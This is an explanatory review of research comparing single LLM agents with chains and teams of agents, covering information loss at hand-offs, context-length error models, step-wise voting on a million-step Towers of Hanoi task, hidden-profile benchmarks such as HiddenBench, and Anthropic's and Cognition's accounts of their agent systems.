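A task with many steps can go to one agent, which keeps everything it has read and written in its context, or to a chain of agents, each of which does a few steps and writes a message for the next. Chains did badly on the short crafting tasks that Kim and colleagues tested. On longer tasks, the better choice depends on how fast an agent's accuracy drops as its context fills and on how much each message leaves out.

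### What a message can carry

Tran and Kiela start from a theorem that favours the single agent. Let Y be the correct answer and C everything the single agent can see. In a chain, a later agent sees only a message M that an earlier agent wrote from C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) is the mutual information between Y and X, or how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y on average. A summary of a document can omit facts that matter, but it can't contain more about the answer than the document does.

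The best achievable accuracy follows the same pattern. Suppose some rule finds the right answer 80% of the time from the message alone. An agent with the full context could write that message itself and apply the rule, so it would also be right 80% of the time. The best rule for the full context is therefore at least as good as the best rule for the message.

The argument assumes, as Tran and Kiela state, that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. A real model can overlook a sentence in a long document, and a short message that repeats the sentence might then help it. The theorem also doesn't account for the work of getting from the context to the answer. The number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, so the message "83 × 97" adds no information, but it saves an agent that needs the factors from having to compute them.

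Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) proved in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that no network of agents that pass messages forward can do better than one decision maker who has the same outside information and uses it in the best possible way. Outside information includes search results and test output. An agent can raise this limit by running a new test, but not by rereading what the others wrote. They also showed that losses add up along a chain. When the final prediction is scored by log loss, each message increases the loss by the amount of information about the answer that was in the previous message but is missing from the new one.

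On 200 MMLU questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7% alone, 41.2% as a relay of two agents and 22.5% as a relay of five, which is no better than guessing among four options. A three-agent relay scored 43.5%, but a version that passed along probabilities for the options reached 75.2%. These losses reflect the design of the relays more than delegation in general, since an agent that passed on the letter it had chosen would have lost almost nothing. Access to new information improved results. On 200 questions about an invented knowledge base, the same model scored 24.3% without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one.

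### One agent and five teams with the same thinking budget

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on MuSiQue questions that link four facts and on FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team most like a single agent was a sequential chain, in which a planner splits the question into steps, each worker solves one and passes on the result, and a final agent writes the answer. Other teams included a debate and an ensemble, in which a judge picks one of several independent answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two benchmarks.

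| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential chain | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent led the chain by about four points at every budget from 1,000 tokens up. The teams led at 100 tokens, but that means little because no system could reason usefully with so few. At 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, debate came within a point of the single agent, but the budget was only an upper limit and the teams used more of it. On MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000, the DeepSeek model used 724 thinking tokens on average and scored 41.7% as a single agent, compared with 3,267 tokens and 33.0% as an ensemble.

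Some of the chain's losses seem to be failures to carry a result through to the end. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the chain was right on 72. The chain considered about twice as many names, but on 23 of the 124 questions the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent did the same on 9 of the 72, so hand-offs can't explain all of these failures.

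The Gemini models showed far less reasoning than their budgets allowed. With a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, Google's interface reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash used 1,687 on average, while the visible reasoning came to about 359, almost the same as with a limit of 1,000. The reported number may include reasoning that the interface doesn't display, so it isn't clear which figure is right. Either way, two systems with the same requested budget can do very different amounts of thinking. Chains produced more visible reasoning than single agents at the same setting because every call added its own.

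This affects the main exception to the single agent's lead, a debate between Gemini 2.5 Pro agents on MuSiQue with a limit of 5,000 thinking tokens. The debate scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for the single agent and 45.5% for the single agent with the prompt that asks for more analysis. But the thinking-token counts from Google's interface were 4,644 for the debate and 1,526 and 2,260, respectively, for the two single agents, so the debate may have won because it used more compute.

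Tran and Kiela corrupted the text to see what happens when a model can't use its context well. They used Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens.

| Corruption | Single agent | Sequential chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% of tokens masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
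| 70% of tokens deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The chain beat the single agent only with heavy replacement or masking, and by at most 2.5 points. The chain's accuracy barely changed even when 70% of the tokens were random, which suggests that the model answered many of these questions from memory. The irrelevant sentences barely lowered the single agent's accuracy. The experiment shows that the ranking can reverse, but not how long a task has to be before a chain wins, because real contexts don't usually fill up with random tokens.

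### When a full context costs more than a hand-off

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models that reversal. In the model, a task has L steps and succeeds only if every step does. The chance that a step fails rises with the amount of text in the agent's context, so a single agent's steps get riskier as its context grows. A fresh agent starts with a short context but relies on a summary of the earlier work, and each summary loses some information.

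Adding hazards is easier than multiplying probabilities, so let the hazard of a step be −ln(1 − ε), where ε is its chance of failure. For small ε, the hazard is almost equal to ε. The probability that the whole task succeeds is e^(−H), where H is the total hazard of its steps.

Their worked example is an agent that goes through a ledger one transaction at a time. The instructions take 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. A summary for a new agent takes 300 tokens, and each hand-off has a cost of 0.02, which means that it ruins the task about 2% of the time. With c tokens in context, a step costs

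0.002 + 0.000005c

A single agent's hazard, the negative log of its chance of success, is therefore 0.009 on the first step, 0.051 on the 22nd and 0.207 on the 100th, where it fails about 19% of the time. If a fresh agent handles each transaction, every step after the first has a hazard of 0.0305, made up of 0.0105 for the step itself with 1,700 tokens in context and 0.02 for the hand-off. This is lower than the single agent's hazard from the 12th transaction on, but because of the earlier hand-offs, the chain's total hazard is lower only for ledgers of at least 22 transactions.

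In general, if each token of context adds λ to the cost of a step, each step adds k tokens, a summary takes s tokens and a hand-off costs h, the chain wins when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Here that is 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5. If λ is zero, accuracy doesn't depend on context length and the chain never outperforms the single agent. Tran and Kiela's theorem describes this case.

Using a new agent for every transaction creates too many hand-offs. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), which is 4.5 in this example. The table uses the same formulas to compare the chances of getting the whole ledger right.

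| Transactions | One agent | New agent every transaction | New agent every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% | 68% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

With five transactions per agent, the crossover moves from 22 transactions to eight. Chains slow the decline but don't stop it, so even the best chain gets only one in six long ledgers right.

### The ledger test

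Anchan and Sen chose the numbers in that example for illustration. They then ran a similar task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, at low reasoning effort with at most 512 tokens per step. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by an ID, such as the release of a hold placed three to twelve steps earlier, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note. They padded each transaction to about 400 tokens.

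In the chain, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. In separate runs, Anchan and Sen measured how the single agent's failure rate grew with context and how much performance was lost in a hand-off. The failure rate rose from 2.7% per step below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. The loss from a hand-off was 0.036 when the note was allowed 300 tokens. From these measurements, they predicted that the chain would begin to outperform the single agent at 10 transactions, and they compared both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths.

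| Transactions | One agent, predicted | Chain, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 61% | 50% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 27% | 6% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 11% |

These figures leave out percentage fees, because an agent with a wrong balance gets every later fee wrong too. Judged by the final balance alone, the chain also won at all three lengths, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4% and 10% to 0%.

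At 100 transactions, the chain did better and used less compute. Both systems wrote about 10,000 tokens per ledger, but the single agent read 2.0 million tokens and the chain 0.2 million, because the single agent rereads its growing context at every step. At 20 transactions, the chain wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly notes, but the single agent still read about twice as many, by a rough calculation from the growth in context.

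The predicted crossover is less certain than the chain's wins. Its bootstrap range runs from 6 to 27 transactions, and no run was shorter than 20, so nobody has observed the single agent winning on short ledgers. The range for the loss from a hand-off includes zero. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete. They tested only one small model on one task, and a stronger model would probably lose accuracy more slowly and reach its crossover later.

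How fast accuracy falls depends on what fills the context. In an earlier pilot, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose in front of arithmetic problems. The model got about 6% of the answers wrong with or without the prose. But as the context grew, it more often failed to put its answer on a final line in the requested format, from no responses at the shortest length to 25.5% at the longest. The ledger was harder because each step depended on earlier parts of the context.

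In this model, a single agent that writes itself a note, clears its context and carries on is the same as a chain of fresh agents. The result is therefore about when to clear a context, and gives no reason to use agents with different roles.

### A million steps without an error

A chain that fails on 90% of 100-step tasks would almost certainly fail on a task with a million steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to bring the error rate of each step close to zero. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In the work they cite, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up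 to five or six disks, and almost never with more.

Each agent in their system, called MAKER, makes one move. Its prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The agent answers with the next move and the resulting position. The system sends the same prompt to several fresh agents and stops when one answer has k more votes than any other. A program also discards answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong. With k = 3 and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, the system made every move correctly. It needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total.

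Unlike the fixed-size majority vote described earlier, this vote ends if the first three answers agree, which they usually do. Otherwise, the system draws more votes.

### Why the margin grows so slowly

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, and all wrong votes go to the same answer. This is the worst case, because scattered wrong votes are easier to beat. A sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has w wrong votes and w + k right ones, for some number w, so its probability is p^(w+k) · q^w. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability q^(w+k) · p^w.

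The sequence in which the right answer wins is (p/q)^k times as likely as its mirror image, and w drops out. This is true for every pair of sequences, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/q)^k to one. The chance of a wrong move is

1 / (1 + (p/q)^k) ≈ (q/p)^k

Raising k by one therefore divides the error rate by about p/q, which is 99 if one vote in a hundred is wrong. The table shows the expected number of wrong moves in the 20-disk puzzle.

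| Margin k | 1% of votes wrong | 0.1% of votes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | 1,049 |
| 2 | 107 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.000001 |

For a task with s steps, the expected number of errors is about s(q/p)^k. To keep the chance of any error below δ, the margin has to satisfy

k ≥ ln(s/δ) / ln(p/q)

so k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With δ = 5% and a million steps, that gives a margin of 3 if 0.1% of votes are wrong and 4 if 1% are. At the lower error rate, a billion steps would need a margin of only 4. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), barely more than k, and the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. Agents can vote in parallel, so a longer task needs more time only in proportion to its number of steps.

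This result depends on voting after every move. If each agent made m moves before the vote, two agents would agree on the right answer only if both got all m moves right, and the expected cost would grow in proportion to 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a move right. With p = 0.99 and m = 1,000, that factor is about 23,000.

Extra votes help only where the right answer is more likely than the wrong one, and a long task needs this to be true at every step. Meyerson and colleagues saw signs that a few steps were much harder than the rest. When they checked 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of sampling to settle. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced these shared errors, and they suggest rewording the prompt between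 votes for harder cases.

### What the agents were given

Meyerson and colleagues put the full strategy for solving the puzzle in every prompt and decided in advance that each step would be one move, so that they could measure execution separately from insight. They call the discovery of good decompositions an open question, but report promising results from preliminary experiments in which agents proposed and voted on ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers, a problem with a well-known decomposition.

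The puzzle's hand-offs also lose nothing, because the position of 20 disks fits in a short line of text and contains everything the next agent needs. Anchan and Sen point out that this is a requirement, because voting cannot restore what a message omits. If the loss at each hand-off is h, the chance of success is at most e^(−(L−1)h), so h would have to be about one in a million for a task of this length. With the loss of 0.036 they measured on the ledger, a chain would have less than a 3% chance of getting through 100 hand-offs even if the agents made no other mistakes. Most long tasks, such as writing a large program, are more like the ledger than the puzzle in this respect.

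### From reliable steps to longer tasks

Voting at each step is a reliability gain in the sense used so far, because a single agent already gets almost every move right. Over a long task, that gain lets a chain complete many more moves. If 1% of moves go wrong, a chain without voting has an even chance of getting through 69 moves. Voting with a margin of 3 raises that to about 670,000 moves, nearly 10,000 times as many, and uses about three times as many calls per move.

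Repeating the whole task and picking the best attempt would not achieve this, because at the same error rate a million-move attempt would succeed only about once in 10^4577 tries. Epoch AI's ten-step toy problem showed the same effect with a checker that confirmed each step. Here a vote can replace the checker because the right move is nearly always the most common answer.

Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution to a problem that a single agent can't solve. This is true of an agent that has to write out a million moves in one context without tools, but much less clear for an agent that can write code, because a few lines of code solve the Towers of Hanoi, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment also has no baseline that clears its context after every move but doesn't vote. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of the Towers of Hanoi and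 a checkers puzzle, includes this baseline and calls it atomic decomposition. By the calculation above, it would make about a thousand mistakes in 20-disk Hanoi even if only 0.1% of its moves were wrong. Fresh contexts keep the error rate from rising with length, and voting makes it low enough for a million moves.

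## Hidden-profile tasks: agents that each hold part of the facts

If one agent could have seen all the facts, a hand-off can lose information but not add any. But when the facts start out divided among several agents, they can combine them only by communicating. The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced a task of this kind, the hidden-profile task, for groups of people in 1985. The facts known to every member favour a wrong option, and the right option becomes clear only when members pool the facts that each holds alone.

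Suppose three people are choosing among three job candidates, A, B and C. Everyone knows A's three weaknesses, B's three strengths and everything about C. Each person also knows only two of A's six strengths and two of B's six weaknesses, and no two people know the same ones. This adds a third candidate to an example in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*.

| Candidate | What each member knows | What the group knows together |
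|---|---|---|
| A | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| B | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |
| C | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses |

If strengths and weaknesses count equally, every member ranks B first, C second and A last. The full set of facts reverses that order. Before discussion, the members vote unanimously for B, and weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, as *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* points out in a similar case about a criminal suspect.

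Groups of people usually fail at hidden-profile tasks. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision on a hidden profile than when all members had all the facts. Discussion tends to return to what everyone already knows. In an example from *Making better decisions in groups*, a panel awarding grants may concentrate on an applicant's track record because every panellist knows it.

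Shared facts come up more often than private ones partly because more members can mention them. If each of three members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact all three know comes up 66% of the time, and a fact only one knows comes up 30% of the time. With seven members, the shared fact comes up 92% of the time and the private one still 30%.

### Why split facts make a clean test

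Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if agents' private facts carry no information about the right answer beyond what their shared facts provide, neither does the transcript of their discussion. This follows from the data processing inequality, because agents write their messages from the facts they have.

In most debate experiments, every agent reads the same question, so discussion can only help agents make better use of the information they already have, which more samples or longer thinking might also do. When the facts are split among agents, discussion can give them information that no number of samples would provide. Without discussion, the hiring committee would still choose B after a thousand votes, because no member would learn the facts the others hold.

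Private facts can also be useless until agents combine all of them. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. An agent that knows only its own bit has a 50% chance of answering correctly. So do two agents that compare bits, because the third bit can change the answer. All three bits together determine the answer. An agent that shares only facts that seem relevant on their own might therefore share nothing.

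Exchanging opinions doesn't solve this either. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If two types are equally likely, both agents correctly estimate a 50% chance of a match, and they learn nothing by exchanging those estimates. In a fuller version with capacity and temperature limits, combining the agents' probabilities by the best available formula gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications to one model gave 60.

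### Three standards for a team

A team can be measured against its average member, its best member, or one agent that has all the facts. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) takes the first two standards from organizational psychology, where weak synergy means beating the average member and strong synergy means matching or beating the best one.

In the hiring example, each of the three members would choose wrongly alone, so a group that finds A beats both its average and its best member. One person with the whole file would also choose A. A team can therefore show strong synergy on a hidden profile and still do much worse than a single agent with all the facts. That single agent is the fairest comparison when someone could put everything into one prompt, which is often also cheaper. The comparison matters less when privacy rules or context size prevent that.

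### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks that was first released in 2025. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. Of those 200, they kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were split among them and they had no discussion.

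In one task, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate. Everyone knows that West City has hotels ready, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One leader knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading into the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, the four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the answer is North Hill, which people can still reach by a driveway.

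The table shows the share of members who chose the right option before discussion, after it, and when one member had every fact from the start.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | One member with all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, same 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| Average of 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2% to 21.7% (range) | 30.1% | 80.7% |

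The human data come from 96 people, who chatted in groups of four for up to 15 minutes. Discussion gave them about 54% of the improvement they would have gotten from having all the facts. The figure was 31% for GPT-4.1 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models.

Stronger models didn't reliably pool facts better. The GPT-5 models reasoned well when given all the facts, but in groups they did no better than much smaller models such as GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in a group that split the facts among its members than it did alone with all of them, and discussion didn't change GPT-5-nano's accuracy. All three Gemini models did comparatively well, including the small Flash-Lite. These are 2025 models, so the ranking may have changed.

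Larger groups did worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion added 35 points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. But groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, and groups of six did better than groups of five. The design also makes larger groups harder to coordinate, because each member holds one fact and the group is meant to need all of them. If each fact comes up independently with probability 0.7, a group of four will mention all its facts 24% of the time, and a group of seven 8% of the time.

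### Facts that agents never mention

To test whether agents fail because they don't share their facts or because they can't combine them, Li and colleagues attached all of an agent's facts to its first message in 18 of the tasks. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could combine the facts once they were visible, so most of the failure came from not sharing them. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion each round helped less, raising accuracy to 71.3% for Gemini and 24.1% for GPT-4.1, perhaps because a summary can't include what nobody has mentioned.

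Weaker groups tended to agree early on the option that the shared facts favoured, before the private facts came up. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at 23.3% after 15 rounds of discussion and fell to 13.3% after 20.

The instructions probably contributed to the failures, because they called for messages of one or two sentences and didn't mention that members held different facts. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their facts differed raised accuracy on the three tasks from 23.3% to 36.7%. Asking them in one sentence to share everything raised it to 46.7%, well below the 73.3% reached with all the facts.

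Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, propose a mathematical account of early agreement. An agent that disagrees with the majority withholds its own answer and states the majority's with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it states its own answer instead, the disagreement leads agents to reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. When almost everyone is wrong, the share of agents who are right is multiplied each round by

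1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The correct minority grows only if this exceeds 1, which requires c < γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, the threshold is 40%. The minority grows by 10% a round if agents withhold 20% of the time, and shrinks by 10% a round if they withhold 60% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by also asking each agent for its answer in a separate, private query. The further withholding rose above a team's threshold, the less the team gained from discussion, on both the researchers' own hidden-profile task and HiddenBench. Asking agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and asking them to value cohesion increased it.

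Reasoning models withheld less information but adopted the majority's answer more readily, and they gained more from discussion when their reasoning was switched off. They also tended to share facts that supported their own choice and leave out the others. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared the decisive facts more often. It used them less well but still gained more from discussion.

This account's main weakness is that it tracks opinions and leaves out facts. Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge that it underestimates how often teams recover, and that those recoveries happen when private clues reach the group. Forcing agents to state their private answers helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models tested this way already did so.

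### Attempts to improve pooling

Li and colleagues also tested a simple remedy. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and votes. On the same 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Flash-Lite.

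These gains are probably too large to expect in general. After ordinary discussion, GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on all 65. The starting scores on the 18 tasks look strangely low by comparison, since 15 of those tasks were a random sample. The remedy also has agents argue against the leading option, which is usually wrong by the benchmark's design. Arguing against it might do harm when the shared facts point to the right answer.

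Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, found a similar problem with notes for a final decision maker. On the classic hidden profile, keeping the rarest facts beat a perfect filter for relevant facts by 23 to 31 points, because the misleading shared facts are relevant too. On average, though, keeping the rarest facts did no better than keeping random ones, and it did better only where the rare facts happened to be the useful ones. In natural discussions, the decision maker was less accurate with the complete transcript than with no notes.

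Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, use a controller to run the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller then asks one agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, provide new evidence or contribute facts. It chooses the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's to challenge or explain, and the agent that has spoken least to provide evidence or facts. On HiddenBench-style tasks with 12 models, Babu and colleagues report better decisions than with fixed or unstructured discussion, and sometimes better than when every agent had all the facts.

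Consilience also offers a statistical guarantee on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best available one, judged by a score that combines uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, new evidence and length. The guarantee does not cover whether the answer is correct. The method uses a lot of compute. Before each message, it tries out all four actions, and each trial needs one new message and a new report from every agent. With four agents, that is at least 20 model calls per message. Beating agents that have all the facts would be impressive, but a comparison at equal compute would be needed to show that its control of the discussion was responsible.

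When agents can't share everything, it can help to ask first. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent knew an error code and the other held a manual with up to 64 entries, and they could exchange only 64 tokens. When the first agent sent the code and the second replied with the matching entry, two Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly. Sending as much of the manual as would fit gave 74 correct answers. A compact encoding that fitted the whole manual into the message removed the difference. Asking first didn't help Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, because it often failed to send the code.

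### Split-fact debate below chance

A controlled test in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit also measured tokens. Five Llama-3.1-8B agents chose among four options. Each agent saw four shared criteria that favoured a decoy, plus two of six other criteria that favoured the right option. A placebo debate replaced each message from another agent with one about a different question.

| Method, 200 questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
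|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote over 5 answers from split facts | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers from split facts | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate with split facts | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Placebo debate | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | – |

Debate was 17 points more accurate than a vote that used almost as many tokens. But the placebo debate did slightly better than the real one, which suggests that much of the gain came from moving agents off the decoy rather than from pooling useful facts. When an agent and all four of its peers named the decoy, the agent changed its answer 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time in the placebo debate. The difference in accuracy between the two debates is less important, since the placebo used 48% more tokens.

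The agents shared all their private criteria on only 6% of the questions. A single agent with all the facts was right five times as often as the debating agents and used a thirtieth as many tokens. These agents ran on a small model, but the larger DeepSeek-R1-14B did no better with split facts. It scored 0% on 50 questions, compared with 100% when it had all the facts.

Scores on a single question can also overstate how well a team pools facts, because the question may need only a few of them. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions about patients and disasters and also reconstruct the full set of facts. Splitting reliable facts among the agents lowered question accuracy by 6.9% and 12.4% in two settings, but the reconstruction score by about 34% in both. The lost facts may matter only if a later question needs them.

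### Teams that don't follow their best member

Pappu and colleagues studied what happens when one member knows more than the others. Teams of four agents discussed a task for four rounds and then voted. In one task, a hidden profile, they ranked four candidates for student body president. When one agent had all the hidden facts, the team's ranking had 99% more error than that agent's own ranking. It still had 74% more error when the team was told who the expert was. The expert was both the best member and the agent with all the facts, so the team failed two of the three standards.

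They also tested teams of different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, including SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Team discussion | Best member | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
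| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. Those figures compare teams with the scores in the last column, which assume that someone always picks a member with the right answer if there is one. On four benchmarks, teams scored within two points of the member that was best overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On MATH-500, they scored 10.5 points below that member. Discussion beat a vote on all five benchmarks, although it probably used more compute.

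There is better evidence that teams underuse expertise. On Humanity's Last Exam, telling the team which member was the expert on each question raised its accuracy to 36%, but the team would have scored 11.5 points higher by following that expert's answers.

In transcripts of the ranking tasks, agents often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. More compromise was associated with larger losses on two of the three tasks, and on all three, teams fell further behind their experts as they grew from two agents to eight. Rankings make compromise easy, because there is always a position in between, so the effect may be smaller on questions with one right answer. Compromise also protected teams from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's results barely changed.

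## Large agent teams in research and software projects

Companies now run agent teams on tasks much longer than benchmark questions, such as hours of web research or writing million-line programs. Developers describe in detail what these teams produced but rarely compare it with the output of a single agent given the same budget.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the team of agents behind Claude's research feature. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, usually three to five. Each subagent researches one part of the question in its own context and returns its findings. The lead agent combines them, starts more subagents if something is missing, and passes the result to an agent that adds citations.

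On an internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2% better than one Opus 4 agent. The post gives only this relative improvement, so the scores could have been 10% and 19%, or 50% and 95%. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

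Anthropic doesn't report giving the single agent and the team equal compute. In its data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised that to 95%. These results are correlational and come from a different test than the 90.2% gain.

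The post doesn't compare the team with a single agent that clears its context from time to time and continues until it has used as many tokens as the team. That would be a fairer baseline, because an agent that never clears its context could fill it before using that many tokens.

The gain probably also depends on the type of question. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, web-browsing teams gained at most 2.9 points. Anthropic found the largest advantage on questions that split into many independent searches and called most coding a poor fit because its parts depend on one another.

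Even on research, the lead agent needed detailed instructions on how to divide the work. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's searches on current supply chains. The prompt now calls for one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, and for more than ten subagents only on complex research.

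### Cognition's case against teams

The day before Anthropic's post, Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave the opposite advice in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). He imagined a team of agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent misreads its task and draws a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A last agent has to combine parts that don't fit.

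Subagents can still make conflicting decisions when both are given the full task, because every action involves small decisions that nobody wrote down, such as the drawing style, and agents that can't see each other's work make them differently. Yan recommended a single agent working in one continuous context, with a second model to compress the history when it gets too long. According to jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he still held in September 2025 that splitting a coding task loses critical information. The argument is plausible, but the 2025 post includes no measurements.

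The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Both thought teams could work when the extra agents only read and search, but doubted that agents could write code together.

By April 2026, Cognition was using teams itself. Yan (2026) writes in *Multi-Agents* that teams work when one agent does all the writing and the others advise or review. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. The review works best when the reviewer has seen none of the coding agent's context, which is long and full of detail after hours of work, and reads only the changes. This fits Anchan and Sen's finding that errors increase as the context fills.

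The bug count doesn't show how many bugs the coding agent would have found by using the same tokens on more tests, or how many of the reviewer's reports were false alarms. The reviewer is also often another copy of the same model with an empty context, so the gain may come more from the empty context than from having a second agent.

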